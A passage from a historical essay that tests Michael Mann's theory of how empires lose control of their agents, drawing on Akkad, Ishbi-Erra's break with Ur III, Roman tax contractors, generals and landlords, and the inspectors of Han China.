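| Height of the first empire | 130 | 40 |
| After it breaks up | 120 | 12 |
| Height of the second empire | 160 | 50 |
| After it breaks up | 145 | 14 |

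The ruler's share rises from 10 percent to about 31 percent and falls back to 10, twice. The process as a whole is not an oscillation, though, because the total does not return to about 100 after each break-up.

The total is the harder figure to find for an ancient society. *Gojko Barjamovic wrote*, by michaelgheller, quotes the Assyriologist Gojko Barjamovic, who sees a "repeated oscillation" between fragmentation and centralisation in Western Asia. But Barjamovic's definition of an empire gives little weight to how large or well integrated a state was, because these are so hard to measure. His observation is therefore compatible with both Mann's theory and Weber's.

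Mann allows for many exceptions. Some break-ups led to a general collapse, and techniques could also start among private groups and pass to the state. The Soviet state, for example, used methods of surveillance and accounting similar to those that capitalist firms had pioneered. These exceptions are realistic but make the theory hard to refute, because an invention may begin on either side and a society may come out of a break-up either richer or poorer. The long-run claim that large agrarian societies became more capable despite repeated political collapses is still testable. It seems right for the Near East between Akkad and Rome, although population growth and new crops or metals could explain some of the change without any dialectic.

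According to Mann, the iron plough, local trade, coinage and wider literacy had moved economic development away from the centre by the time of Assyria and Persia. Compulsory cooperation became less productive, and so less attractive to rulers. But the same changes also brought new contacts between regions, which helped to spread a common upper-class identity that a king could use to govern.

### How writing passed from scribes to traders

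Mann traces this process most fully for writing. Scribes at the temple storehouses of early Mesopotamian cities drew simple signs to record who possessed what and who owed what to the community. Their records made property more secure and tied the surrounding countryside more closely to the storehouse. Scribes later developed cuneiform, a script of wedge-shaped signs that could represent syllables. It was still a bureaucratic tool when the kings of Akkad used it for orders, accounts and legal decisions.

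By then other people could see how useful writing was. Around 1000 BC the alphabet and parchment became common, and the main pioneers of writing were now peasant traders, village priests and trading peoples such as the Arameans, Phoenicians and Greeks. Cuneiform scribes had to learn hundreds of signs, but an alphabet had fewer than thirty, so merchants no longer needed years of schooling or a professional scribe. Mann argues that these groups, usually without despotic rulers, became as powerful as the despotic empires, so writing helped to undermine the despotism it had earlier strengthened.

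Writing spread less neatly than this outline suggests. Merchants from the city of Assur were writing thousands of business letters in cuneiform from a trading colony in Anatolia in about 1900 BC, some nine centuries before the alphabet became common. The alphabet itself probably began when speakers of a Semitic language in Egypt or the Sinai adapted Egyptian signs to their own language. They may have worked for the Egyptian state, but they were hardly senior officials leaving with its secrets. Writing could spread by copying alone, without any king losing an official.

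Later events fit the dialectic well. The Assyrian and Persian kings, who ruled much larger empires than Akkad, used the script and language of the Arameans for much of their administration. This simplified form of writing, which their predecessors' scribes had not invented, let their officials write to one another across most of the Near East.

### Akkad

Akkad, often called the first empire, is an early and difficult test of Mann's account. Its founder, Sargon, conquered the city-states of southern Mesopotamia in about 2300 BC, and his dynasty held them for roughly a century and a half. Much of the evidence for its first kings comes from royal inscriptions that scribes copied centuries later from monuments now lost. The kings put up these monuments to boast of their victories, so historians distrust the numbers in them.

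The south, known as Sumer, was hard to incorporate into a larger state. The cities' chief gods nominally owned most of its farmland. Each city's people also believed that its borders were divinely sanctioned, and there was almost no neutral ground between cities. *Power Centralization during the Empire of Akkad*, a page from a Harvard course site, quotes the Assyriologist Piotr Steinkeller, who thought that this made any idea of unification "theoretically unthinkable". In the north, a territorial state with larger ambitions had already existed around Kish, so northern kings had some experience of ruling more than one city.

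Sargon appointed governors from Akkad over the conquered cities, and they brought Akkadian administration with them. According to one of the later copies, 5,400 men ate before him every day. Historians often take them for a standing army, although some may have been courtiers or craftsmen. If each ate the three pounds a day that Alexander's soldiers needed, Sargon had to find more than thirteen wagonloads of food daily. Feeding them gave him men at hand who did not depend on the governors or have to go home for the harvest. But men who ate with the king every day could not also supervise a governor in Ur.

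He also made his daughter Enheduana high priestess of the moon god Nanna at Ur. Steinkeller argues that Sargon wanted a counterweight to the local governors and a power base of his own in the south. In his reconstruction, marrying a priestess to a male god was an old northern custom. The dynasty later gave such priestesses the southern title *en*, which had belonged to the high priest of the goddess Inanna, probably to make the custom more acceptable in the south. This looks like an early attempt to create a shared upper-class culture.

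When Sargon died, Ur, Umma, Adab, Lagash and other southern cities revolted against his son Rimush. He defeated them, and his inscriptions record tens of thousands of people killed, captured or driven out. One of the rebels, Meskigala of Adab, seems to have governed his city before Sargon conquered it and to have kept his post afterward, so Sargon had evidently not replaced everyone. We would expect such a revolt after the death of a conqueror who relied on defeated elites. It is much weaker evidence for Mann's claim about disappearing agents, since men like Meskigala had their own followers before they served Akkad.

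Rimush may have tried to solve the problem with land. Benjamin Foster, another Assyriologist quoted on the Harvard page, suggested cautiously that Rimush punished the province of Lagash by giving much of its land to his followers. Favoured people received large tracts and gave parts of them to their own retainers. The page describes this as a way of centralising power. In the short run it probably was, because loyal men replaced disloyal ones. But it also created landholders with dependants in a distant province, which is the first step in Mann's account of military land grants. We do not know how many of these families still obeyed the king two generations later.

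Rimush's brother and successor Manishtushu bought land in the north for his retainers instead of seizing it. This must have cost him more at first, but he did not have to fight the previous owners.

His son Naram-Sin faced a wider revolt. Kish and Uruk each chose their own king, and other cities joined them. Naram-Sin claimed to have won nine battles in one year. A Sumerian poem, which may be by Enheduana herself, describes how a rebel at Ur drove her from her temple. If the poem is partly true, the rebels saw the priestess as one of the king's agents and removed her along with the rest. Kish lay close to Akkad, so distance alone cannot explain why the revolt spread.

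Afterwards Naram-Sin had himself worshipped as a god, which may have helped him take over land belonging to other gods. He and his son Shar-kali-sharri bought estates around Umma and Lagash at modest prices. Steinkeller regards these sales as disguised confiscations. The temple managers who received the money did not own the land, so the payments were really bribes. He thinks many of these managers became keen supporters of the crown and went on running the same estates for it.

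This was a clever way to avoid another war, but the king still depended on the old managers to tell him what the estates yielded. Steinkeller's evidence is about how the crown acquired the land and does not show how much the managers later kept for themselves.

After Shar-kali-sharri the empire fell apart quickly. The Sumerian King List, which scribes compiled later, has the line "Who was king? Who was not king?" before the names of four men who ruled for a total of three years. Gutians from the Zagros mountains took control of part of the country, and some researchers think a long drought had already weakened the empire. At Lagash a man called Puzur-Mama, who had apparently governed the city for Akkad, took the title of king. He is the closest match in this history to Mann's disappearing agent, but he may have acted only after the centre had stopped functioning, in which case his independence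 resulted from the collapse and did little to cause it.

Akkad therefore supports some parts of Mann's account better than others. Conquest clearly gave its kings more land, soldiers and clerks than any earlier Mesopotamian ruler is known to have had. The irrigated south also suited close supervision of labour, though nobody can tell whether total output rose. The great revolts came mainly from cities with strong traditions of independence, soon after a conquest or under a new king. Officials who slowly turned state property into their own are much harder to find in the surviving records.

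The aftermath fits Mann's dialectic better. In about 2100 BC, kings from the city of Ur reunited most of Mesopotamia and kept far more written records in governing it. Tens of thousands of their administrative tablets remain, covering even small deliveries of sheep and barley. Akkad's scribal methods had survived the fall of its kings, and at first the officials of another centralised state used them most.

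### Ishbi-Erra and the king's grain

Historians call this later state Ur III, because its kings belonged to the third dynasty of Ur. Its last king, Ibbi-Sin, came to the throne in about 2028 BC and lost most of his provinces within a decade. Ishbi-Erra, one of the king's own officials, took some of them. His story survives in a group of letters between the king and his servants.

In the letters, Ibbi-Sin sends Ishbi-Erra north with 20 talents of silver to buy grain for Ur, where food is short. Ishbi-Erra reports that he has bought 72,000 *gur*, a measure of about 300 litres. But Amorite raiders have entered the country, so he has stored the grain in the city of Isin and cannot bring it to Ur. He asks the king to send 600 boats, each able to carry 120 *gur*, and to put him in charge of defending Isin and the holy city of Nippur. Ishbi-Erra stays in Isin, and other governors begin to defect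 to him.

From Ur, Ibbi-Sin could not tell whether Ishbi-Erra really feared an ambush or meant to keep the city. If the king refused him the command, he might lose the grain to the Amorites, but if he agreed, he would give command of troops to an official who already held a large food supply. The 72,000 *gur* would have fed 30,000 men for a year at a male labourer's usual ration of about 60 litres of barley a month.

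The letters may not be genuine. No originals survive, and most of the surviving copies come from scribal schools of the eighteenth century BC, more than two hundred years after the events. Students wrote them out as exercises, and the copies differ from one another. Some scholars think they are based on real letters from the royal archive, while others think teachers composed some or all of them. The numbers look a little too neat. Twenty talents are 72,000 shekels, which buys 72,000 *gur* at one shekel each, exactly the capacity of 600 boats of 120 *gur*. One shekel was a standard price for a *gur* in the accounts of the period, so the sums might be genuine, but they would also have suited a school arithmetic exercise.

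Better evidence for the outcome comes from ordinary documents of the time. Mesopotamian scribes dated their tablets by the name the king gave each year. In one province after another, they stopped using Ibbi-Sin's year names early in his reign. At Isin they used year names chosen by Ishbi-Erra while Ibbi-Sin was still king in Ur. We can therefore be confident that Ishbi-Erra, a former servant of Ur, made himself king at Isin before Ibbi-Sin fell. The letters are the only evidence for the silver, the boats and the wording of Ishbi-Erra's excuses.

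In one of the letters, Ibbi-Sin contemptuously describes Ishbi-Erra as a man from Mari, a city far up the Euphrates. If that is true, he was an outsider in Isin and probably had no family estate there to protect. In that case he had hardly had time to go native, so that cannot explain why he kept the city. According to the letters, he kept it using grain he had bought with the king's silver and a military command he had asked the king to give him.

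## Rome: tax companies, provincial armies and landlords

Roman officials are much easier to follow than Akkadian ones. Mann (2013), in *The Roman territorial empire*, another chapter of his 1986 book, calls Rome's history "the most fascinating historical laboratory available to sociologists", because 700 years of written records and archaeological remains come from recognisably the same society. In that time tax contractors, generals and landlords all took revenue or troops that the government considered its own. The government controlled the contractors fairly well, and the generals for long periods, but it never found a lasting way to control the landlords.

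### The companies that taxed Asia

The Roman Republic governed its provinces with very few people. A governor arrived with a handful of assistants, often stayed only a year or two, and had no permanent tax office. Private contractors called *publicani* collected many of the taxes. *The Publicani and the Governors of Asia* (Wang, 2025) reports that they also organised public games and supplied armies. Most *publicani* belonged to the *equites*, a wealthy order just below the senators, and they formed companies to take on larger contracts.

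The tax companies' best business was in Asia, a rich province in what is now western Turkey. In 123 BC the tribune Gaius Gracchus passed a law that had the censors in Rome auction the right to collect Asia's tithe, a tenth of the harvest, for five years at a time. *Roman Taxation and Monetary Production* calls the law a milestone, though historians still disagree about whether contractors had worked in Asia before. A town in Asia could hardly bid for a whole province at an auction in Rome, so the contract went to a large Roman company.

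One man made the bid for the company. Guarantors pledged land to the state in case the company failed to pay, and partners put up the money. A chairman ran the business from Rome while his deputy managed the collectors in the province. Poitras and Geranio (2016) found that the ancient sources do not support the busy market in company shares that modern writers often describe.

If a company bids 1,000 talents a year, spends 100 on collection and brings in only 900 after a bad harvest, it loses 200, and the guarantors may lose their land. In principle the treasury has sold this risk and still receives its 1,000. But in 61 BC the company that held the Asian contract told the Senate that it had bid too much in its eagerness to win, and asked to be let off. The politician and lawyer Cicero privately thought the request disgraceful but supported it to keep the equites on good terms with the Senate.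 In 59 BC Julius Caesar cut what the company owed by a third. A company with enough political allies could therefore keep its profits in good years and pass part of its losses back to the state.

The governor was supposed to protect taxpayers from the collectors, but he also had to think about his return to Rome. Provincials could prosecute a former governor there for extortion, and Gracchus had given the seats on the jury to equites. In the 90s BC Publius Rutilius Rufus, a senior official in Asia, helped his governor restrain the contractors. A jury of equites convicted him of extortion in 92 BC. He went into exile in Asia, where the people he had supposedly robbed welcomed him.

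The threat of punishment keeps officials honest only if the judges punish the right people. A governor of Asia who let the companies overcharge probably ran less risk than one who stopped them. The general Lucullus faced a similar risk when he relieved the province's debts in about 70 BC. Rome had demanded 20,000 talents from the province after a war, and the province's cities had borrowed the money from Roman financiers. According to the biographer Plutarch, the cities had repaid twice the original sum and still owed 120,000 talents. Lucullus capped interest at one percent a month and let creditors take no more than a quarter of a debtor's income, and the debts were gone within four years. The lenders paid politicians in Rome to attack him, and he gradually lost his command.

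### Verres and the farmers of Sicily

A governor could also rob a province without much help from Rome's financiers, as Gaius Verres did when he governed Sicily from 73 to 71 BC. The Sicilian tithe was much harder to abuse than the Asian one, at least in theory. Under rules the Romans had kept from an earlier king of Syracuse, the governor auctioned it every year in Sicily itself, one city at a time, so local people could bid.

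Verres got round these rules with an edict that required farmers to hand over whatever the collector said they owed. They could sue afterwards if he had taken too much, but few dared to, since Verres controlled the courts and his associate Apronius held many of the contracts. Cicero, who prosecuted Verres in 70 BC, said that the number of farmers fell from 84 to 32 in three years at Leontini, and from 250 to 80 at Agyrium. He put the total theft at 40 million sesterces.

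Cicero was prosecuting Verres and wanted to win. Verres left Rome after the first hearing, so Cicero published most of his accusations without having to defend them in court. But some of his best evidence came from the account books of a company that collected customs duties in Sicily. Its agent in Syracuse had complained to the partners that Verres was shipping out goods without paying duty. Over a few months the unpaid duty came to 60,000 sesterces, which at five percent meant goods worth 1.2 million.

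The company had good reason to watch the governor, Verres, since his smuggling reduced its profits. But Verres made friends with its local manager, and the directors in Rome removed the damaging letters from their files. Cicero found copies in a former chairman's house. He also found loans in the Sicilian accounts to a "Verrucius", a name that someone had clumsily altered.

According to Cicero, Verres used to say that he had set aside his first year's profits for himself, the second year's for his lawyers and protectors, and the third and most profitable year's for the jury. The jurors were senators, because the dictator Sulla had removed the equites from the juries. Senators could be lenient to a fellow senator who robbed a province, just as equites had been lenient to the companies. The prosecution of Verres succeeded, but only after his victims had endured him for three years.

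### Cities and salaried officials take over

In the early 40s BC Caesar took the Asian tithe away from the companies and told the cities to collect a lower, fixed sum themselves. Generals could still demand more. In 41 BC, to pay his troops, Mark Antony demanded nine years' taxes from the province within two years.

Augustus, the first emperor, and his successors extended the change. They counted people and property in the provinces and made city councils responsible for the direct taxes on land and persons. Salaried officials called procurators supervised the councils. The emperor appointed and promoted the procurators, so they had good reason to want his favour. The companies kept collecting customs duties for much longer, as we would expect if contractors are most useful where revenue is hard to predict.

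This worked much better than the old system, partly because a single ruler who expected to be in power ten years later had reason to care whether farmers stayed on their land. But the councillors were local landowners who knew the district better than any company from Rome did, and they could use that knowledge to tax their own estates lightly.

### Why soldiers followed their generals

Roman soldiers were originally property owners who went home to their farms. In 107 BC the general Marius accepted volunteers who owned nothing. The change was probably more gradual than ancient writers suggest, but later armies contained many men with no farm to go back to. These men hoped for land when they left the army. The Senate offered no regular pension, so they depended on their general to win a vote granting them land, and therefore wanted him to stay powerful after the war.

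When political opponents in Rome tried to transfer Sulla's command to Marius in 88 BC, Sulla marched on the city. All but one of his senior officers refused to follow him, but the soldiers did. According to the historian Appian, they feared Marius would take other men to a profitable war in the East. When Pompey returned from the East a generation later, each of his soldiers received at least 6,000 sesterces, about thirteen years' pay. Mann reports that the largest shares of the spoils were 500 times the smallest.

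Augustus tried to make himself the only man who could reward soldiers. In AD 6 he set up a military treasury with 170 million sesterces of his own money, and afterwards funded it with taxes on inheritances and auction sales. A legionary who completed his service received 12,000 sesterces. Pay had doubled since Pompey's time, so this was again about thirteen years' pay, but it now came from the treasury rather than from his general. Augustus also spread the legions along the frontiers under governors he chose himself.

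For more than two centuries this usually kept generals obedient. Most exceptions came when an emperor fell without an accepted heir, as in AD 68 and 193, and several commanders fought to replace him. Septimius Severus won the war that began in 193. He raised the soldiers' pay, and he and his son redrew provinces so that no governor had more than two legions.

From the 230s, however, emperors often had to fight on the Rhine, the Danube and the Euphrates at the same time. Soldiers on a neglected frontier wanted their own emperor to pay them and lead them against the invaders they faced. They might proclaim a successful general emperor whether or not he had planned it, and he could hardly go back to being a loyal subject afterwards. More than twenty men ruled between 235 and 284, and most died violently.

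Some historians have seen class war in these events. Michael Rostovtzeff thought peasant soldiers were taking revenge on the rich cities. Mann accepts that booty from a city may have been a peasant's only realistic way to become much better off. But to get it, the soldier had to obey a commander who was almost certainly a rich landowner.

### Seizing the throne and keeping a region

When Severus marched to Rome in 193, he took over the whole government and needed it to keep working. Egypt's taxes still went to the emperor, who was now Severus. A general who kept a region for himself did a different kind of damage, because its taxes and soldiers no longer served the rest of the empire.

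In 260 the Persians captured the emperor Valerian. His son Gallienus was busy in Italy and on the Danube. On the Rhine a commander called Postumus defeated a band of raiders and shared their booty among his men. According to a much later Byzantine account, Gallienus's officials in Cologne demanded the booty back. The soldiers proclaimed Postumus emperor, besieged the city and killed Gallienus's young son. Postumus then ruled Gaul, Britain and Spain. He appointed his own consuls and issued his own coins, but never marched on Rome. In 269 his soldiers killed him because he would not let them plunder Mainz, which suggests that they had more control than he did. The last of his successors, Tetricus, surrendered in 274 to the emperor Aurelian, who later made him a governor in Italy.

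In the East the nobleman Odaenathus of Palmyra, a trading city in the Syrian desert, drove back the Persians in Gallienus's name, and Gallienus gave him authority over much of the region. After Odaenathus was murdered, his widow Zenobia ruled on behalf of their son, and in 270 her army took Egypt. Her coins at first showed both Aurelian and her son. She claimed full imperial titles for the boy only when Aurelian was about to attack. Aurelian defeated her in 272.

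Odaenathus was already a local magnate when Gallienus promoted him, so he had not gone native. Postumus fits Mann's idea of a disappearing agent better, although he still claimed to be a Roman emperor. *La otra transición* (Wickham 1984), the Spanish version of an article on the end of the ancient world, describes these third-century breakaways as faithful copies of the empire under men who, at least at first, hoped to rule all of it. The resemblance may have made reunification easier. Tetricus's officials already used Roman titles and collected Roman taxes, so Aurelian could take them over.

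### How taxes drove trade

A breakaway ruler also needed money for his army, and the frontier provinces did not produce enough. Soldiers' spending stimulates the work of farmers and craftsmen, an effect Mann calls "military Keynesianism". It should have been strongest on the frontier, and Mann notes that trading centres often grew up near the legions' headquarters. But much of the soldiers' pay came from provinces hundreds of miles away.

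In *Taxes and Trade in the Roman Empire* (1980; republished with an afterword by Jongman, 2017), Keith Hopkins divided the empire of the first two centuries AD into an outer ring of frontier provinces where the armies were stationed, an inner ring of richer provinces such as Spain, Syria and Egypt, and a centre in Italy. The armies and the capital spent more tax than their regions paid, so the inner ring had to earn back its taxes by selling them goods.

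Suppose a Spanish district pays 100 talents a year in coin, and the government spends 20 of them nearby and 80 on the Rhine. After a few years the district will run out of coins unless it sells about 80 talents' worth of goods elsewhere each year. Wheat is too heavy to carry far overland, so peasants sell it in the nearest town, where it feeds craftsmen who make cloth, leather or pots. Merchants sell these lighter goods to the soldiers and bring the money back to Spain, where the tax collector can take it again.

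Hopkins called his argument speculative and qualified it in several ways. Egypt and North Africa paid much of their tax in grain, which stimulated no return trade. Uneven rainfall and the location of mines would have caused plenty of trade without any taxes. He also pointed out that a peasant could raise his tax money by growing more wheat or by eating less of it. Trade grew in both cases, but only growing more wheat made the empire richer, so increased trade is rather weak evidence for Mann's claim that compulsion raised output.

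Hopkins refined the model about fifteen years later, after much criticism. *The State and the Economy*, a more recent reassessment, argues that taxes before AD 300 were fairly low but higher than Hopkins had thought. It agrees with him that taxation and government spending helped trade.

The model may also help explain why some breakaway regimes lasted. A general who held only a frontier province lost the subsidy that fed his men, but Postumus had Spain as well as the Rhine army, and Zenobia had Syria and Egypt.

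### Diocletian's larger state

Diocletian, who became emperor in 284, took the danger from generals seriously. He shared power with three colleagues so that an emperor could be near each threatened frontier. He roughly doubled the number of provinces and increasingly put troops under separate commanders who had no control over taxes. A commander who wanted to rebel now needed a civilian official to cooperate in supplying him.

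This remedy was sensible but expensive. Mann says that Diocletian doubled both the army and the bureaucracy. *M I Finley on the dynamics of the Roman Empire* (2015) reports the historian Moses Finley's estimates of about 300,000 soldiers before 180 and perhaps 600,000 later, in a population of some 60 million. The larger army amounted to about one soldier per hundred people, and the rest of the population had little to spare for its upkeep.

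The government now took much of the land tax in produce instead of coin, which by Hopkins's reasoning would have done less for trade. The government also needed to know who was farming each piece of land, so emperors ordered peasants to stay where the tax registers listed them. This increasingly tied the *coloni*, tenants who farmed a landlord's land, to that land. Emperors now had their own reasons to help landlords keep tenants from leaving, as landlords had long wanted.

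In his 1977 article, Mann describes what followed. Landowners tried to pass the heavier taxes on to peasants who were already close to subsistence. Some land went out of cultivation. Peasants put themselves under the protection of powerful neighbours, and large estates tried to produce everything they needed, which made the estates less dependent on markets and officials. Landlords and peasants cooperated against the state, "not to transform it, but to evade it". The government sometimes had to use its reserve troops to collect taxes, which weakened the defences those taxes paid for.

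Historians disagree about how badly peasants suffered. Mann thought it virtually certain that some died as a result. Aurelio Bernardi argued that most peasants survived by avoiding the tax with their lords' help. Finley doubted that Roman peasants were any hungrier than poor peasants in his own day, whose numbers kept growing. If Bernardi is right, the state became poorer even though much of the countryside did not.

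### Protection from the tax collector

Tax records from sixth-century Egypt show why a landlord's protection was attractive. Wickham calculates that the state took between a quarter and a third of the average harvest there. A tenant commonly gave up half his crop, and the landlord paid the tax out of that, keeping only 17 to 25 percent of the harvest. On church land near Ravenna in about 555, tax took 57 percent of what the tenants paid, and the rest was rent. Rates were probably lower in the early fourth century, and Egypt may have paid more than other provinces.

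Suppose a peasant owns his land, harvests 100 measures and pays 30 in tax. A powerful neighbour offers to keep the collector away in return for the land and a rent of 20. The peasant keeps 10 more measures, the neighbour gains an estate, and the treasury loses 30. Salvian, a priest writing in Gaul in the 440s, complained that peasants who made such bargains often found that they owed the tax as well as the rent.

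City councillors usually collected the taxes and had to make up any shortfall themselves. Wickham has little sympathy for them, since many made good money from the job, but a councillor could hardly force his way onto a senator's estate. Sometimes the state's own officers obstructed collection. In the 380s the orator Libanius complained that villagers in Syria were paying army commanders, whose salaries came from taxes, to protect them from the collectors. His own tenants had used the same protection to stop paying him rent.

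Emperors issued six laws against such patronage between 360 and 415. They ordered patrons to pay their clients' missing taxes, which would have made the bargain pointless if anyone had enforced it. In the last law, for Egypt, they accepted that the patrons would remain and required only that someone pay the taxes.

Peasants may have had little freedom to choose. *Late Antiquity to the Early Middle Ages* (2011), the historian Jairus Banaji's reply to Wickham's later work, argues that Wickham exaggerates the control peasants had in the late empire. *A peasantry in search of a lord and protector*, a Times Higher Education review of that work, emphasises that even free peasants looked for a lord who could protect them from other predators. Some peasants must have had to choose between a landlord's men and a tax collector's, with no good way to refuse both.

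### Living on tax and living on land

Wickham thinks the deeper conflict was within the upper class. Rich Romans gained from taxation when they held public office, but the only place to put much of the money they made was land, on which they owed tax. Once a man's estates were large enough, he had more to gain from avoiding tax than from holding office.

While the emperor could still pay an army from taxes, he had some hold over landowners, because any who rebelled would face soldiers who didn't depend on them. The Germanic kings who took over the western provinces in the fifth century settled most of their soldiers on land instead. This greatly reduced the taxes they needed, since the army had been by far the largest expense, but it also made the soldiers less dependent on the king.

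The kings of the Franks, who ruled Gaul, kept taxing land for another two centuries. Rates fell to less than a tenth of the grain, but even that outraged people who could see that the money mostly enriched the king. In 548 a crowd at Trier killed the royal tax collector Parthenius. Later kings gave churches tax exemptions to win their support, much as they gave away land. By the ninth century only scraps of the Roman tax remained, under various local names. Without the tax, a king had little except estates to reward his followers with.

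### Why the East survived

The western empire broke up in the fifth century, and its last emperor in Italy lost his throne in 476. The eastern empire, governed from Constantinople, lasted almost a thousand years more. It had the same tax system and the same laws against patronage, and Wickham points out that the early evidence for patronage as a serious problem comes from Egypt and Syria, in the East. If landlords who sheltered taxpayers had been enough to destroy the state, the East should have fallen too.

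He therefore treats the Germanic invasions as decisive, and calls them an external and almost accidental force. They kept the army too busy to deal with tax evaders. They also let western landowners imagine life without an emperor, since a Germanic king might protect their estates and ask for less.

The Vandals crossed to Africa in 429 and took Carthage, its chief city, ten years later. The western emperor lost his richest source of grain and revenue, and better auditing could not have brought it back. In 444 Valentinian III admitted that he couldn't pay his army and introduced a tax on sales. Losing territory also made tax evasion worse. If ten provinces each pay 10 talents and three of them fall, the other seven must pay over 14 each to fund the same army, and landlords' offers of protection become more attractive.

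Mann follows the historian A. H. M. Jones, who argued that the East survived because its enemies were weaker and its frontiers were easier to defend. Jones also thought the invaders' loose organisation helped them, because they could raid, disappear and live off plunder without caring much if the Romans burned their homes. The sea and the walls of Constantinople kept these invaders away from Egypt, Syria and most of what is now Turkey. Those provinces kept paying taxes, and in the 440s the eastern government could afford to promise Attila the Hun 2,100 pounds of gold a year.

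Geography is probably only part of the explanation. In *Rethinking Late Antiquity*, Rossi compares Wickham with Perry Anderson, who thought that eastern aristocrats had closer ties to the state than the great landowners of the West did. Rossi finds Wickham better at describing how western landowners drifted away from the government than at explaining why it could not win them back.

The seventh century is a harder test of the geographical argument. The eastern empire lost its richest provinces, Syria and Egypt, to Arab armies, much as the West had lost Africa. Yet what remained of it kept its government and went on collecting taxes. According to Rossi, Wickham attributes this to the eastern state being better at tying powerful men's wealth and prestige to their work for the government. An eastern aristocrat who abandoned Constantinople had more to lose than a western senator, who could keep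 his estates under a Gothic king.

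## Han China: inspectors who became governors

The eastern Roman government survived partly because powerful men depended on it for their careers. China's Han emperors (206 BC–AD 220) relied on the same kind of dependence. They appointed, paid and could dismiss the men who ran about a hundred large districts, and they sent other officials to inspect them. Han China is therefore a good test of whether a professional bureaucracy can control distant officials. Historians call the dynasty Former Han until AD 9, when Wang Mang, a powerful relative of the imperial family by marriage, took the throne. They call it Later Han from its restoration in AD 25.

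### Kingdoms for the emperor's relatives

The bureaucracy was older than the Han dynasty. As de Crespigny explains in *An Outline of the Local Administration of the Later Han Empire*, rival Chinese states had set up frontier districts called commanderies, each under an administrator whom the ruler could dismiss at will. After the state of Qin conquered the others in 221 BC, its ruler, the First Emperor, divided the whole country into 36 commanderies. Some of his advisers wanted him to give land to his sons and ministers instead, so that they would support the throne. He replied that hereditary lords had caused the wars he had just ended.

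The Qin dynasty fell within four years of the First Emperor's death. Gaozu, the founder of the Han, returned to the older practice of giving territory to kings and marquises, who received almost two-thirds of the empire. By the time he died in 195 BC, he had removed nearly all the kings who were not his relatives. He presumably hoped that family loyalty would do what Qin's officials had failed to do.

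Loyalty weakened as family ties became more distant. Gaozu's nephew Liu Pi was king of Wu, near the mouth of the Yangtze, for about forty years. According to the historian Sima Qian, he minted coins from his own copper and made salt from the sea, so he did not need to tax his people. After the crown prince killed Liu Pi's son in a quarrel over a board game, Liu Pi stopped coming to court.

In 154 BC that crown prince, now the emperor Jingdi, began to confiscate land from the kings, and seven of them revolted. Liu Pi called up every man between 14, the age of his youngest son, and 62, his own age. The emperor's brother, the king of Liang, blocked the rebels while an imperial general cut off their supplies, and the revolt collapsed in about three months. Four of the seven rebel kings ruled parts of Qi, a kingdom the court had divided into six ten years earlier. The division had weakened each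 king, but it also meant that more kings had reason to fear losing their land.

In 145 BC the emperor took over appointing the kings' officials. The kings had to live in their kingdoms and received part of the taxes, but no longer governed. By AD 2 there were 83 commanderies and 20 kingdoms, and de Crespigny finds no real difference in how officials ran them. No later Han emperor faced a comparable revolt by his relatives, so the bureaucracy had solved one serious problem. But emperors now depended on about a hundred appointed administrators.

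### Why inspectors had a low rank

In 106 BC the emperor Wudi grouped the commanderies and kingdoms outside the capital district into thirteen regions and gave each an inspector to investigate conditions there, according to the historian Michael Loewe. Officials' ranks were named after nominal yearly salaries in piculs, a measure of grain. An administrator ranked at 2,000 piculs and an inspector at only 600, which put him below even the heads of some counties, as de Crespigny notes in *The Recruitment System of the Imperial Bureaucracy of Later Han*. An inspector could not give orders to administrators or county heads, but he could report them directly to the capital.

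The inspectors also had a narrow brief. Cai Zhi, a Later Han writer on government, lists six matters for them to investigate, and they were to leave everything else alone. One was powerful families who held too much land and bullied the weak. The other five concerned administrators who, for example, ignored edicts, punished people cruelly, promoted their favourites or took bribes from local magnates. Since an inspector did not collect taxes or command troops, he could offer little in return for a bribe except to keep quiet about what he found.

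Nobody recorded why Wudi chose such junior men, but officials later argued about the choice. In 8 BC two ministers complained that it was improper for the low to oversee the high, and the court replaced the inspectors with provincial governors ranked at 2,000 piculs. Three years later the minister Zhu Bo persuaded the court to restore the inspectors. He said that inspectors were eager because they held a low rank and could expect to become administrators after nine years, or sooner if they did outstanding work. The new governors, he argued, were already near the top, and the mediocre ones mostly looked after themselves.

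This resembles Myerson's advice to postpone an official's rewards, but a reward nine years away has a limited effect at first. Suppose the promotion is worth 1,000 to the inspector on the day he gets it. If he values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, the promotion is worth 387 to him when he starts and 900 when he has one year left. A new inspector therefore has much less to lose by taking a bribe than an experienced one.

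The army had a similar arrangement. According to Brill's *The Administrative Structure of Later Han*, the officer who inspected the five regiments near the capital ranked at 600 piculs, well below their colonels and below the colonels' deputies, so the low rank of inspectors was probably deliberate. But it also made inspectors easier to resist, and administrators often defied them. The court brought provincial governors back in 1 BC and returned to inspectors in AD 42, so it evidently found neither arrangement satisfactory.

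### The rule against serving at home

The Han also tried to separate officials from their relatives. An administrator could not serve in his home commandery, nor an inspector in his home province. A county's senior officials could not even come from the surrounding commandery. In Later Han the court extended this rule of avoidance to families connected by marriage. Nor could men from two provinces supervise each other's home areas, since each could have protected the other's family. In the 170s the scholar Cai Yong complained that posts in two northern provinces had long been vacant because so few candidates qualified.

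The rule did not apply to most of the staff. An administrator arrived with one or two centrally appointed assistants and found bureaus full of local men, who knew which families owned which fields. Runan commandery had 37 counties and 2.1 million people in about AD 140, according to de Crespigny's *Provinces and Commandery Units of Later Han*. People joked in a rhyme of the 160s that the real administrator of Runan was Fan Pang, the local man who ran its personnel bureau, and that Zong Zi, the outsider who held the post, only signed his name.

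Fan Pang's position mattered because his bureau also chose candidates for the imperial service. Each year the commanderies together nominated about 200 men as "Filial and Incorrupt". From AD 92 a commandery could nominate roughly one man for every 200,000 inhabitants. Nominees had to come from good families or have a reputation for scholarship, so a district's leading families were well placed to be chosen. The nominees usually served about three years as cadets at the palace, and many then became county heads. An official who had served three years at the 2,000-picul rank could also place a son among the cadets.

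De Crespigny describes a bargain between the emperor and local magnates, who kept the peace and helped bring in taxes while imperial recognition strengthened their hold over their neighbours. Xie and Brown (2011), in *Between Heaven and Earth*, find that centrally appointed officials also acted as brokers for local interests. An outsider had good reason to do so, because he could hardly collect taxes if his whole staff opposed him. The rule of avoidance probably prevented many administrators from favouring their own relatives, but it left them dependent on staff from local families.

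### Who watched the inspectors?

Inspectors, like administrators, depended on other people for information. An inspector's locally recruited assistants watched the commanderies for him, although no assistant could watch his own home commandery. At first, when the head of a province accused an administrator, the highest ministers sent their own staff to check the charge. Guangwu, the first Later Han emperor, ended this practice. The official Zhu Fu objected that the emperor trusted his provincial supervisors, who in turn trusted their assistants, so clerks with salaries of 100 piculs were deciding the fate of men with salaries of 2,000.

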